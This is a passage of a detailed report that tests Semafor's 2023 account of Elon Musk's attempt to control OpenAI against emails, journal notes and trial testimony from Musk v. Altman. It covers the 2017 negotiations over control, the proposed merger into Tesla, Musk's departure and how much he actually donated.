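# Semafor's 2023 report on Elon Musk's attempt to control OpenAI, and what later evidence showed

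## What Semafor reported in March 2023

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its co-chairs were Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who then ran the startup accelerator Y Combinator. Musk left the board in February 2018, and both he and OpenAI attributed his departure to a conflict of interest with Tesla. On 24 March 2023, the news site Semafor published a different explanation. Its reporter Reed Albergotti wrote that Musk had tried to take over OpenAI, and that when his co-founders refused, he left and stopped the money he had promised. Readers had little way to check this at the time. Musk has since sued OpenAI, and the case has made public much of the founders' correspondence, as well as sworn testimony given in April and May 2026. These records confirm the core of the story but not all of its dates and sums, and Musk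 gives his own account of why he fell out with the others.

### The founding and the official account of Musk's exit

In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) gave its goal as advancing AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning scientist who had worked at Google, became research director. Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, became OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever and Brockman wrote the announcement. They thought AI might one day match people at virtually every intellectual task, roughly what the field calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). They wanted a leading institution to exist by then that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. They planned to encourage researchers to publish and promised to share any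 patents with the world.

The founders had Google in mind as their opponent, though the announcement didn't name it as one. Fortune (2015) noted in its coverage of the launch that much AI research was happening inside a few large companies, and listed Google first. In a May 2015 email to Musk, later an exhibit in the lawsuit, Altman argued that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway and that someone other than Google should do it first. On launch day Musk told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" by organizations they knew well.

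OpenAI announced that Musk, Altman, Brockman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, Y Combinator's Jessica Livingston and three organizations had together "committed $1 billion", and that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this over the next few years. The announcement did not include a breakdown by donor or a schedule of payments. This caused trouble later because it allowed very different interpretations of how much Musk personally owed.

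On 20 February 2018, OpenAI (2018) announced that Musk would leave its board, in two sentences of a post headed "OpenAI supporters" that was mostly about other people. OpenAI said he "will continue to donate and advise the organization" and that, because Tesla was becoming more focused on AI, his leaving would "eliminate a potential future conflict". The conflict was thus one that had not yet arisen, and nothing in the post hinted at a quarrel. OpenAI also welcomed several new donors, among them Jaan Tallinn and Gabe Newell, and thanked Hoffman for a significantly larger contribution. It was broadening its base of funders because its next phase would need more people and more compute, the computing power that trains AI models. Brockman, Sutskever, Altman and Holden Karnofsky remained on the board. The press accepted OpenAI's explanation. Huddleston (2018), in *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board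 of an AI Safety Group*, reported in Fortune that Musk was going because of potential conflicts with his work at Tesla.

### The story as six claims

Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023) runs as one continuous narrative. For checking, it helps to take it apart:

1. In early 2018 Musk told Altman that OpenAI had fallen fatally behind Google.
2. He proposed to take control of OpenAI and run it himself.
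3. Altman, Brockman and others at OpenAI refused, and a power struggle followed.
4. The conflict of interest with Tesla was not the real reason he left.
5. He had promised roughly $1 billion over a period of years and had given $100 million, and his payments stopped after he left.
6. The gap left the nonprofit unable to pay for training AI models, and so led towards the for-profit arm of 2019.

Albergotti was more guarded about the Tesla conflict than many of the people who later retold his story. He allowed that there was "some truth" in the rivalry, since Tesla had already hired away Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's best researchers, to lead its work on autonomous driving. But he reported that few people at OpenAI thought the conflict was why Musk was leaving, and that most employees were not entirely convinced when Musk dwelt on it in a farewell speech at the office. This is decent evidence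 of what employees believed, but weaker evidence of Musk's reasons, which they were guessing at.

Near the top, Semafor's article says the founding donors had pledged $1 billion "as a group", but further down it says Musk alone had promised roughly $1 billion. It does not explain how the two figures fit together. They may be the same promise, since Musk had offered in a 2015 email to cover whatever the other donors did not. The $100 million figure for Musk's contribution matches one he had tweeted nine days before publication, but it is much too high. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his contribution at $38 million.

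The last claim involves several steps. Musk's payments stopped. That autumn, some people at OpenAI saw that staying at the front was about to become more expensive because of the transformer, a neural-network design from Google's research group Google Brain that kept improving as developers fed it more data. OpenAI decided to build on transformers. On 11 March 2019 it announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit arm that capped what investors could earn and passed any excess to the nonprofit, and less than six months later it took $1 billion from Microsoft. In this account, costs would have risen even if Musk had kept paying, so his withdrawal and the cost of the new models were separate pressures. In the newsletter that carried the article to subscribers, Albergotti and Matsakis (2023) tied the change to Musk more directly, writing that by going back on his pledge he had helped bring about what he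 was now criticizing.

Albergotti's article does not cover the summer and autumn of 2017, when Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were already negotiating over a for-profit company and who would control it. A reader of the article would naturally assume that the idea of a for-profit came up only after Musk had left.

### Sources and opinion

Semafor spoke to eight people "familiar with the inside story" and named none of them. Albergotti did not specify how many had taken part in the conversations he described, or whether any had shown him a document from the time. He attributed Musk's warning about Google, the power struggle, the broken pledge and Musk's fury when ChatGPT succeeded to "people familiar with the matter." He gave no specific attribution for the founders' refusal or for the statement that the nonprofit could no longer afford to train models. The statement about the nonprofit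 reads like a conclusion, which either the sources or the reporter may have drawn.

He also cited tax documents, but only to show that Altman added the title of president to his directorship in 2018, not to support the sums of money.

OpenAI declined to comment and Musk did not answer a request, so the article contained no confirmation or denial from either side. On the day of publication, Musk tweeted a picture of the puppet Elmo with a caption about AI being in the hands of "a ruthless corporate monopoly". In the newsletter, Albergotti explained that the story "wasn't easy to get" because many people in the technology industry feared Musk's wrath. That is a believable reason for anonymity, but it is also consistent with the sources not much liking Musk. Details such as the staff's reaction to his speech suggest that at least some of the eight sources had worked at OpenAI or were close to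 people who had, so their accounts may well have favoured OpenAI's version.

Semafor puts a reporter's opinions under a separate heading, here "Reed's view", which contains several of the article's most quotable lines. In that section, Albergotti argued that the dispute had little to do with OpenAI's for-profit status. He thought Musk was stung at having no part in the hottest thing in technology after helping to found OpenAI and choosing to leave. He attributed Musk's motives to ego, power and a "genuine desire" to bring in AI safely, adding that Musk might believe only he could do it. He saw Altman's story as a comeback after the failure of his first startup. These are opinions, and later emails can test them only indirectly. The separation between news and opinion is imperfect, however, because the news section uses the word "reneged", which implies that Musk had made a firm promise, and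 that is disputed.

### Timing and reception

Semafor published the article while Musk was publicly criticizing OpenAI. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had drawn wide attention to the company. In December Musk, who by then owned Twitter, cut off OpenAI's access to Twitter's data. On 17 February 2023 he tweeted that OpenAI, created as an open-source nonprofit and a "counterweight to Google", had become a closed, profit-maximizing company that Microsoft effectively controlled. On 15 March he asked how a nonprofit to which he had given about $100 million had become a for-profit worth $30 billion. Albergotti said those tweets prompted his reporting. He reported that Musk had tried to take over the nonprofit and then stopped funding it, which put Musk in a poor position to object to how it funded itself afterwards.

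Altman had responded to Musk the day before on Kara Swisher's podcast. He called Musk "a jerk" and said that most of the charges Musk had tweeted were untrue and that Microsoft did not even have a seat on the board. He also said he thought Musk really did care about the future. Within hours of Semafor's report, Prakash (2023) covered the interview and Semafor's findings together in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a ‘jerk’*.

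Later coverage changed the story slightly. Prakash wrote that Musk had "offered to lead" OpenAI, which is milder than proposing to take control of it. Gizmodo's *Elon Reportedly Pulled Out of OpenAI* kept the takeover proposal but reported a pledge of more than $1 billion by Musk, Hoffman, Thiel and others as money they had already put into the venture. In September, a Fortune (2023) article about xAI, Musk's new AI company, and Altman mentioned the rejected offer in one sentence of background. All three outlets credited Semafor for what happened in 2018, so their accounts relied on the same eight people.

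### The evidence that came later

Firmer evidence came out because Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, which VentureBeat dates to 29 February 2024. In a post on 5 March, five of OpenAI's founders said they would ask the court to dismiss every claim, and quoted from four email exchanges with Musk (OpenAI, 2024). They chose the emails to show that Musk had wanted control and had accepted the need for a for-profit. Fortune (2024) reported OpenAI's warning that more embarrassing documents would surface if the case reached discovery, when each side can demand the other's internal records.

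OpenAI (2024) published a second, much longer batch on 13 December 2024, in reply to a new filing by Musk. It contained whole email threads, text messages and a company registration, arranged along a timeline under the title *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. OpenAI largely chose documents that support that claim, and some passages are blacked out. The dated messages deserve much more weight than the narration around them. In the narration, for example, OpenAI recounted a call in which Musk said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, but it attached no record of the call.

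Musk's lawyers also quoted selected passages in a filing, taken from Brockman's private journal, which they had obtained through discovery. OpenAI responded on 16 January 2026 with *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which accused them of cherry-picking and printed longer extracts. These clearly support OpenAI on one point. The filing said Musk insisted in September 2017 that OpenAI remain essentially a "philanthropic endeavor", but the fuller notes of that call show him working out how to move from a nonprofit to "B-corp or C-corp or something", meaning some form of for-profit company. Other parts of the longer extracts hurt OpenAI. In November 2017 Brockman wrote of Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted the notes in her order sending the case to trial (Fortune, 2026).

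Apart from the lawsuit, Musk and OpenAI both had commercial reasons to care how the history was told. Musk owns a competitor, and OpenAI maintains a web page where it attributes his conduct to jealousy and regret that he left.

The trial exhibits are less one-sided, because each party could put in what the other had left out. The parties also could not choose which exhibits to release, since U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman Mar 16 2026* (2026) required counsel to make every admitted exhibit public by three o'clock each day. Musk, Altman and Brockman all testified under oath, and the public could listen live from 4 May, according to the notice for U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Musk v. Altman trial*. Cross-examination is a better test than a blog post, though the witnesses had a great deal at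 stake and were recalling conversations from more than eight years earlier. Two weeks into the testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no smoking-gun document had emerged, and the judge remarked that the case came down to whom the jurors would believe. The jurors did not have to decide that, because they found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late.

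## The bid for control in 2017 and the Tesla proposal of 2018

Semafor reported that in early 2018 Musk told Altman that OpenAI had fallen fatally behind Google, proposed to take it over, and was refused. The founders' correspondence confirms each of these events, but it shows that Musk demanded control and was refused in August and September 2017, when OpenAI was doing well and the founders were planning a company together.

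### A company to pay for computers

On 12 June 2017 Sutskever emailed Musk that OpenAI would need ten times as many GPUs, the processors used to train neural networks, within one to two months. Researchers had learned to spread a single experiment over hundreds of processors, so a laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete. A month later he wrote that he wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. Donors could perhaps have covered that, but Sutskever expected hardware costs to rise exponentially every year. He said only that the hardware needed to build AGI should cost less than $10 billion in total. OpenAI published both emails in December 2024.

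Musk was already open to a for-profit structure. Before OpenAI launched, he had suggested an ordinary company with "a parallel nonprofit". In December 2016, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), he wrote to colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". After a meeting on 13 July 2017, Brockman texted Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but perhaps no longer was. Brockman added that he and Sutskever agreed. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation of the released correspondence, contains Sutskever's list of coming work from a week later. The list included "Designing the for-profit structure" and merger terms with Cerebras, a startup that was designing AI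 chips.

On 11 August an OpenAI program beat the world's best players at the one-on-one version of Dota 2, a competitive video game. Musk emailed the others that night: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." According to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* (2026), he described the 2017 talks about a for-profit at trial as "brainstorming". His messages from the time make the talks look much firmer.

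### The late-August meeting

The founders agreed that they wanted a company but disagreed about who would control it. Brockman testified that the disagreement came to a head at a meeting in late August. Musk had just given each of his co-founders a Tesla Model 3, which Brockman took as an attempt to butter them up, according to TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*. Sutskever had a painting of a Tesla to give him in return. WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’* reports that Sutskever and Brockman proposed sharing control. Musk thought about it for several minutes, declined, and stormed around the table, and Brockman thought Musk would hit him. Instead, Musk grabbed the painting and, on his way out, asked when the two would be leaving OpenAI. He also said he would withhold his funding. LBC reported that he would do so until they had resolved the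 matter, while WIRED reported that he would do so until Brockman and Sutskever quit.

The Nightly's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk* reported that Musk had "physically threatened" Brockman. That goes further than the testimony it quoted, in which Brockman described his fear but nothing Musk had said or done to him. The story rests on the word of Brockman, a defendant with a stake in OpenAI worth about $30 billion. Musk's temper at the time is documented, however. Just after midnight on 28 August, Zilis sent him a summary of what Brockman and Sutskever were still unsure about. He replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that she should "encourage them to go start a company".

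Zilis's summary is one of the more useful documents in the case because she wrote it for Musk and said she wasn't advocating any of it. Brockman and Sutskever did not object to Musk having control at the start. They could accept him having more control if he put in more time, and Zilis thought that 5 to 10 hours a week might get him "near full control". Their one fixed condition was an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI if they created it. The agreement had to guarantee that power would spread out after the first two or three years, whatever happened to the other founders in the meantime.

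Talks continued after the August meeting. WIRED reported that the two sides were in contact again that night through Musk's chief of staff, and by 4 September Brockman and Zilis were texting about board seats.

### Shares, seats and votes

Musk wanted most of the shares, the post of chief executive, and four seats on the board.

One of the texts of 4 September describes Musk as "fairly non-negotiable" on a stake of 50 to 60%. OpenAI attributes the message to Zilis and the online archive attributes it to Brockman, but either way it is a secondhand account of Musk's position. A draft ownership table from the same month gives Musk 51.20% and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each, with some of the rest reserved for employees. Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, sent it to him as the version "that Ilya and Greg are proposing", so two of the co-founders were by then offering Musk a majority.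 They had probably bargained him down to it. Altman testified that an early figure from Musk was 90% and that it later softened but "always was a majority", as CTV News and DW both reported. Zilis's August summary is also consistent with this, since she thought Brockman and Sutskever might settle for stakes slightly above a tenth of Musk's, and in the September table each had more than a fifth. The bargaining was not friendly, and Musk answered one of their proposed tables with "Guys, you are pushing too hard here."

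His reasons for wanting so much are less well documented. Piedmont Exedra reported that Brockman gave a version of OpenAI's Mars story under oath, saying Musk wanted a bigger stake because, if OpenAI achieved AGI, it would help pay for a colony there. Musk's own explanation was that he was providing almost all the money.

Sutskever first suggested three board seats for Musk and one each for himself, Brockman and Altman. Musk replied on 13 September that he should be able to appoint four members. Three of six seats would have let him block a decision but not pass one alone, while a fourth would have given him a majority. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", because he wanted the board to grow to 12 members, and probably to 16 if it really ended up "deciding the fate of the world".

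| Board | Musk's seats | Musk's share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 directors (Sutskever's suggestion) | 3 | 50% |
| 7 directors (Musk's opening board) | 4 | 57% |
| 12 directors (Musk's rough target) | 4 | 33% |
| 16 directors (Musk's larger figure) | 4 | 25% |

Musk called 25% his "min comfort level". If the board had grown as he described, he would have lost his majority fairly soon, because the eighth director would have brought him down to exactly half the board and the ninth to less than half.

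But the same email required all but one of the existing directors to agree before anyone could be added to the board or removed from it. Two dissenters could therefore keep a new director out, whatever the board's size. Musk would have appointed four of the first seven directors, so any two of his appointees could have stopped the expansion that was supposed to end his control. The other founders could also have blocked new directors, which would have protected them if Musk had tried to pack the board with allies. A deadlock would have favored Musk, though, because the board would have stayed at seven, with his side ahead by four votes to three.

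This is an inference from the wording, and Brockman and Sutskever did not make the argument in their later letter. Musk may well have meant to give up control, and the email does not read like a trap. He wrote it after midnight, said he was "super tired", asked whether it seemed reasonable, and remarked that if everyone they had invited onto the board was against them, "we should probably lose". But he offered only a forecast, not the guarantee, with a limit of two or three years, that Brockman and Sutskever had asked for in August. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports consistent testimony from Altman, who said Musk told him that he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect.

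Meanwhile Musk texted Zilis and others that they should get going on "the OpenAI B Corp, as I promised Greg and Ilya", adding that he still had not heard from Altman. On Musk's instructions, Birchall set up Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., registered on 15 September. It was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. The name followed the pattern of SpaceX's formal name, Space Exploration Technologies. Musk acknowledged in testimony that he had ordered the filing and said it turned out not to be needed.

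### The letter of 20 September

Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted. On 19 September they were considering a final commitment, including a promise not to recruit colleagues away. The next afternoon Sutskever sent Musk and Altman a letter from himself and Brockman, with the subject line "Honest Thoughts", saying they had realized they were making a mistake.

They told Musk that they wanted to work with him so much that they would give up equity and personal control to do it. But they worried about the consequences for the world, because the proposed structure gave him "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want that, but the negotiation had convinced them that control mattered to him a great deal. As an example, they reminded him that he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though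 he said he hated the job. Musk had long feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They shared that fear, and thought it was a bad idea to create a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. They also worried that Musk would buy Cerebras through Tesla, which had to seek a return for its shareholders and had no obligation to OpenAI's mission.

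Brockman and Sutskever were more critical of Altman than Semafor's story suggests. They credited him with having "stood his ground" on long-term control of AGI while they were ready to let it go. But they had not been able to trust his judgment fully because they didn't understand his "cost function", a machine-learning term for what a system optimizes. They did not understand why he too cared so much about being chief executive, and said his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

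They also criticized themselves, writing that they hadn't pushed on control because they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They ended by asking all four to meet that day.

Musk replied nine minutes after the letter went out, "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He said they could do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they committed to stay. He also wrote, "Discussions are over." Within the hour he added that this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table". Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

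Semafor reported that Altman and the other founders "rejected Musk's proposal". That is a fair summary of the outcome, but the refusal was less clear-cut than it suggests. Brockman and Sutskever turned Musk down in person in August, nearly accepted in mid-September, and then wrote a letter asking for another conversation. It was Musk who withdrew the offer. There was a "power struggle", as Semafor reported, but it was not simply Altman and Brockman against Musk. Two days after the letter, Zilis told Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, found them "childish at times", and was taking ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them.

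### What the founders said under oath

At trial, Musk did not deny that he would have had a majority. "If I'm providing almost all the money here," he testified, initial control "would make sense", and he said it would have faded as investors came in. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reported his testimony that his stake was meant to dilute quickly. He blamed the others for the break, saying they had "gone back on what they had agreed on previously" and really wanted a for-profit in which they owned as much as possible.

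There is some support for this. Brockman and Sutskever admitted in their letter that they had been about to commit and had not spoken their "full truth" during the talks. Brockman's private notes are more damaging. In September 2017 he wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself what would take him to $1 billion, according to Fortune. He thought accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both their ability to choose and the economics. Brockman testified that he used the journal to puzzle things out and that it contained contradictory statements, which is plausible for a diary. Even so, money was clearly on his mind in the same month that he told Musk he was willing to give up equity. But the worry about control was not necessarily a pretext, since Zilis had recorded it as their non-negotiable point more than three weeks before the letter.

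In his most quoted testimony, Altman said that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk replied that he hadn't thought about it much but that maybe it should pass to his children. Altman called this "particularly hair-raising". OpenAI had made the same claim in January 2026 without publishing any notes of the conversation, so the claim depends on the memory of people on one side of the lawsuit. By Altman's account, Musk was thinking aloud, not stating a term. Still, the remark suggests that Musk did not expect his control to end soon.

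Sutskever is a somewhat better witness on this than Altman or Brockman. He helped remove Altman as chief executive in 2023 and wrote a memo accusing him of a "consistent pattern of lying", so he had little reason to do Altman a favour. Sutskever testified that he had admired Musk, but that the push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

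### Tesla

After the talks collapsed, Musk asked for two more seats on the nonprofit's board, among other conditions for resuming his donations. The others did not agree. According to an account OpenAI published in 2026, a few weeks later he was arguing that OpenAI should merge into Tesla. Brockman's notes of 6 November 2017 support this timing. He wrote that they would have liked the for-profit best "but we prefer the non-profit to tesla".

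Over the winter the founders considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a public sale of cryptocurrency tokens. OpenAI says Musk approved the idea in mid-January 2018. On 31 January Karpathy, by then at Tesla, sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. Google had 83, and the strongest universities had 20 to 30 each. Within an hour Musk wrote to Brockman, Sutskever and Altman that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that he would not support the coin offering. His email matches Semafor's first claim almost exactly in both date and substance.

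The rest of the email fits less well. Musk wrote that he could think of only two paths, "a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla AI", and perhaps both at once. Expanding OpenAI would take far more in donations and more credible people on its board. He said he would cut his involvement to near zero unless things improved. He did not ask to run OpenAI or propose a merger in this message, although according to OpenAI's 2024 timeline, he said OpenAI would certainly fail "unless we merged into Tesla". Brockman replied that evening that he wanted a major expansion of OpenAI. He thought they should "try our best to remain a non-profit", but noted that the people he had been talking to were much keener to invest than to donate.

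Karpathy raised the merger in an email to Musk shortly before midnight. He wrote that OpenAI was burning cash and could not reach the scale to compete with Google. Turning it into a for-profit might bring in investment, but building a product would take attention away from research. The most promising option he could see was for OpenAI to "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". OpenAI's researchers would speed up Tesla's work on self-driving, and the extra car and truck sales would then pay for AI research. Just before four in the morning, Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman, commenting that Karpathy was "exactly right". About fourteen hours earlier Musk had seen two paths, but he now wrote that no route except Tesla could "even hope to hold a candle to Google". He still thought the chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small.

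The others did not accept the Tesla proposal. OpenAI says that its team did not want to work at Tesla, and Altman testified that being absorbed by a car company would not have fitted OpenAI's mission. Musk resigned from the board that month.

Semafor's second claim, that Musk proposed to take control of OpenAI and run it himself, seems to combine two episodes. In 2017 he asked for personal control of a new company that would sit alongside the nonprofit, and in 2018 he wanted OpenAI to join Tesla, which he already ran. A source recalling the Tesla plan five years later could reasonably call it a takeover, since Musk would have been in charge. He and Brockman also both proposed to talk on 1 February, and the published emails do not record what they said, so he may have asked for more in conversation. But his demands to be chief executive, hold most of the shares and appoint most of the first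 board all date from the summer and autumn of 2017. OpenAI had just won at Dota when he made his bid for control, and the co-founders who resisted him also wanted a for-profit company, whereas Semafor presented the bid as his remedy for an OpenAI that was losing to Google.

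## Musk's departure and the promised money

Musk resigned from OpenAI's board less than three weeks after telling Sutskever and Brockman that Tesla was their only hope against Google. The court record broadly supports Semafor's suggestion that the conflict of interest with Tesla was not his main reason, but much of the article's account of the $1 billion he had promised needs correcting.

### Why he left

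Musk's conflict of interest began about eight months before OpenAI's 2018 post, which called it a potential future conflict. In June 2017, while co-chair of OpenAI, Musk hired Andrej Karpathy away from it to direct Tesla's computer-vision work. He wrote that OpenAI's people were "gonna want to kill me, but it had to be done", according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. That October he told a co-founder of Neuralink that he could recruit from OpenAI too. When OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, raised the recruiting at trial, Musk answered that "it's a free world", Bloomberg reported.

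Musk intended to recruit more people from OpenAI. California Insider reported that on the day he resigned, he and Zilis texted about whether he could get Sutskever to move to Tesla. She asked whether she should stay on good terms with OpenAI to keep information flowing. Musk replied "Close and friendly," but said he was going to "actively try to move three or four people" to Tesla.

By then, though, the conflict existed mostly because he had given up on OpenAI. In his email of 31 January, he had warned that he would "publicly reduce" his association with OpenAI unless things improved. According to OpenAI, he told staff at a farewell meeting on 20 February to pursue the path they saw to raising billions of dollars a year. He said he would do advanced AI research at Tesla, the only place he believed could get that much funding.

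That account of the meeting comes from one side, but Musk gave the same explanation in private. In November 2018 he wrote to Gabe Newell, the video-game executive who had become an OpenAI donor, that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI could muster the resources" to counter Google and had decided to try through Tesla instead. This is probably the best evidence of his motives, since he wrote it more than five years before he sued. Altman also testified that Musk had lost faith in OpenAI's chances, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which also reported an email in which Musk said OpenAI was not a "serious counterweight" to DeepMind. Musk wrote that email in December 2018, ten months after he left, so it is weaker evidence of what he thought in February.

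In his testimony, Musk put more weight on distrust. He said he "became uncomfortable by degrees" with OpenAI's direction, according to Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight*. He did distrust his co-founders in September 2017, when he complained of giving them "free funding" to create a startup, but he wrote that to explain why he was withholding money. His 2018 messages about leaving are mainly about resources and Google.

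It is harder to tell whether he also left because the others had refused him control. OpenAI makes that connection in its own account, and Semafor's article implies it. In the January email, Musk said that he was unhappy with how OpenAI was being managed and that he would not stay in a position where people overestimated his influence. He would presumably have stayed involved if the others had accepted either his 2017 terms or the Tesla merger. But he resigned five months after the control talks ended, and he gave Newell a different reason.

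### The $1 billion

Altman had first asked for much less. Field reports that in October 2015 Altman suggested Musk commit $100 million and asked whether Musk could donate another $30 million over five years. Musk wanted to discuss governance first, because he didn't want to fund something that turned out to be heading in the wrong direction.

Altman and Brockman were planning to raise $100 million, but Musk emailed that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and should say they were starting with a $1 billion commitment. He added, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

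Taken literally, this was a guarantee that the total would reach $1 billion. If other donors had given $600 million, Musk would have owed $400 million, and if they had given the whole billion, he would have owed nothing. A personal promise of $1 billion would have required him to pay the full amount whatever anyone else gave. The other donors gave only about $95 million by the end of 2020, so the guarantee would have required about $905 million from Musk, nearly as much as a personal promise.

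In counterclaims filed in April, OpenAI (2025) alleged that Musk himself "pledged $1 billion in donations". But in a motion that October, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its donors had committed $1 billion, which matches the launch announcement. Musk partly conceded the alleged pledge at trial, testifying, "I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars, yes," according to Robertson's coverage for The Verge.

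Semafor's word "reneged" is defensible but harsh. Musk offered to make up any shortfall and didn't cover the large one that followed. But "up to" sets a maximum, and neither the launch announcement nor the passage OpenAI published from his 2015 email gives a date for payment. Other founding donors' gifts also fell short of the announced sum. All of OpenAI's donors together gave about 13% of it between 2016 and 2020.

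### How much he gave

Musk gave the $100 million figure in a tweet on 15 March 2023. Mollman (2023) covered the tweet in Fortune the next day, in *Elon Musk fumes over OpenAI becoming ‘$30B market cap for-profit’*, and Semafor gave the same amount the following week. By May, Musk had publicly halved the figure, according to The Tribune's *Musk never donated $100 mn to ChatGPT developer OpenAI*. Later figures are lower still.

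| Date | Who gave the figure | Musk's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Musk's tweet; Semafor | about $100 million |
| May 2023 | Musk | $50 million |
| 2024 | Musk's complaint | more than $44 million |
| March 2024 | OpenAI | less than $45 million |
| January 2026 | Judge Gonzalez Rogers | about $38 million |
| April 2026 | Musk, under oath | $38 million |

The lowest figure is the most reliable because both sides accept it and the judge broke it down. In her order sending the case to trial, published on FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, she wrote that Musk gave $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017. He also paid $12.7 million for OpenAI's office space between September 2016 and September 2020. Subtracting the rent from the total leaves about $25 million, or five quarterly gifts.

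Musk gave to OpenAI indirectly, which helps explain why a report that The Tribune described in May 2023 traced only about $15 million to him. He first gave through YC.org, a Y Combinator charity, because OpenAI did not yet have its tax exemption. Later he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gives up ownership of the money and takes the tax deduction, then recommends which charity should get the money. A search of public filings for payments from Musk to OpenAI could therefore miss much of what he gave.

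The difference of about $6 million between Musk's complaint and his testimony is still unexplained. He also gave four Teslas, which Lopatto and Robertson reported were a donation to OpenAI under the facts both sides had agreed, but four Model 3s are worth far less than that. OpenAI's "less than $45M" is consistent with $38 million, but the complaint's figure is not.

As for the $100 million, Musk argued at trial that he had contributed more than cash. He said he had also lent OpenAI his reputation, and that "these things have value". Michigan Public (2026) reported that he included such intangibles in his estimate of his total contribution. He may think of the $100 million that way, but in his tweet he said he had "donated" it.

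In its October 2025 motion, OpenAI calculated from its tax filings that charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020 totaled about $133.2 million, which makes Musk's share about 29%. His share was probably much larger at the start, and Bloomberg described him as OpenAI's biggest financial backer at the time of the 2017 talks. He seems to have overestimated his part later. In October 2022 he texted Altman that he had provided "almost all the seed, A and most of B round funding", which is hard to reconcile with 29% unless he meant only the first year or two.

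### When the payments stopped

Musk's large gifts to OpenAI ended nine months before he left, and he kept paying the rent for more than two years after his departure. Semafor's article instead reported that he left and then stopped his payments.

The last $5 million gift was in May 2017, according to a deposition that Robertson cited. That date fits the sums, since five quarterly gifts ending then would have begun in spring 2016. PBS dated the whole $38 million to between December 2015 and May 2017. That end date is right for the quarterly gifts, but most of the rent was paid later.

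The next gift was due in August. That month Jared Birchall, Musk's money manager, told him he had "held off" on sending it and asked whether to keep doing so. Musk said yes. The founders were still negotiating over the for-profit company, and Musk could still hope to get his way. His "final straw" email came weeks later. OpenAI correctly said in 2024 that he withheld funding in the middle of the discussions. Altman's testimony, as reported by The Mendocino Voice, placed the cutoff later, after Musk did not get his way.

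The pause in Musk's quarterly gifts put pressure on his co-founders, whether or not he intended it to. Altman and Brockman soon assured him that they wanted to continue with the nonprofit, but the gifts never resumed. Musk had some reason to be suspicious, since Brockman wrote in his private notes that November that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit".

Musk kept paying for the offices, however. According to FindLaw's text of the order, he gave just under $10 million after he resigned from the board, with the last payment on 14 September 2020. That was about a quarter of everything he gave, so OpenAI was right when it announced in 2018 that he would "continue to donate", though it didn't mention that his largest gifts had already stopped. *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle* reports that Musk testified he gave over $10 million more after his co-founders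 reassured him about the nonprofit, which is about what the rent from late 2017 onwards would come to. He said he stopped paying the rent because he no longer trusted Altman after OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive license to GPT-3, its language model.

### Whether the lost money led to OpenAI LP

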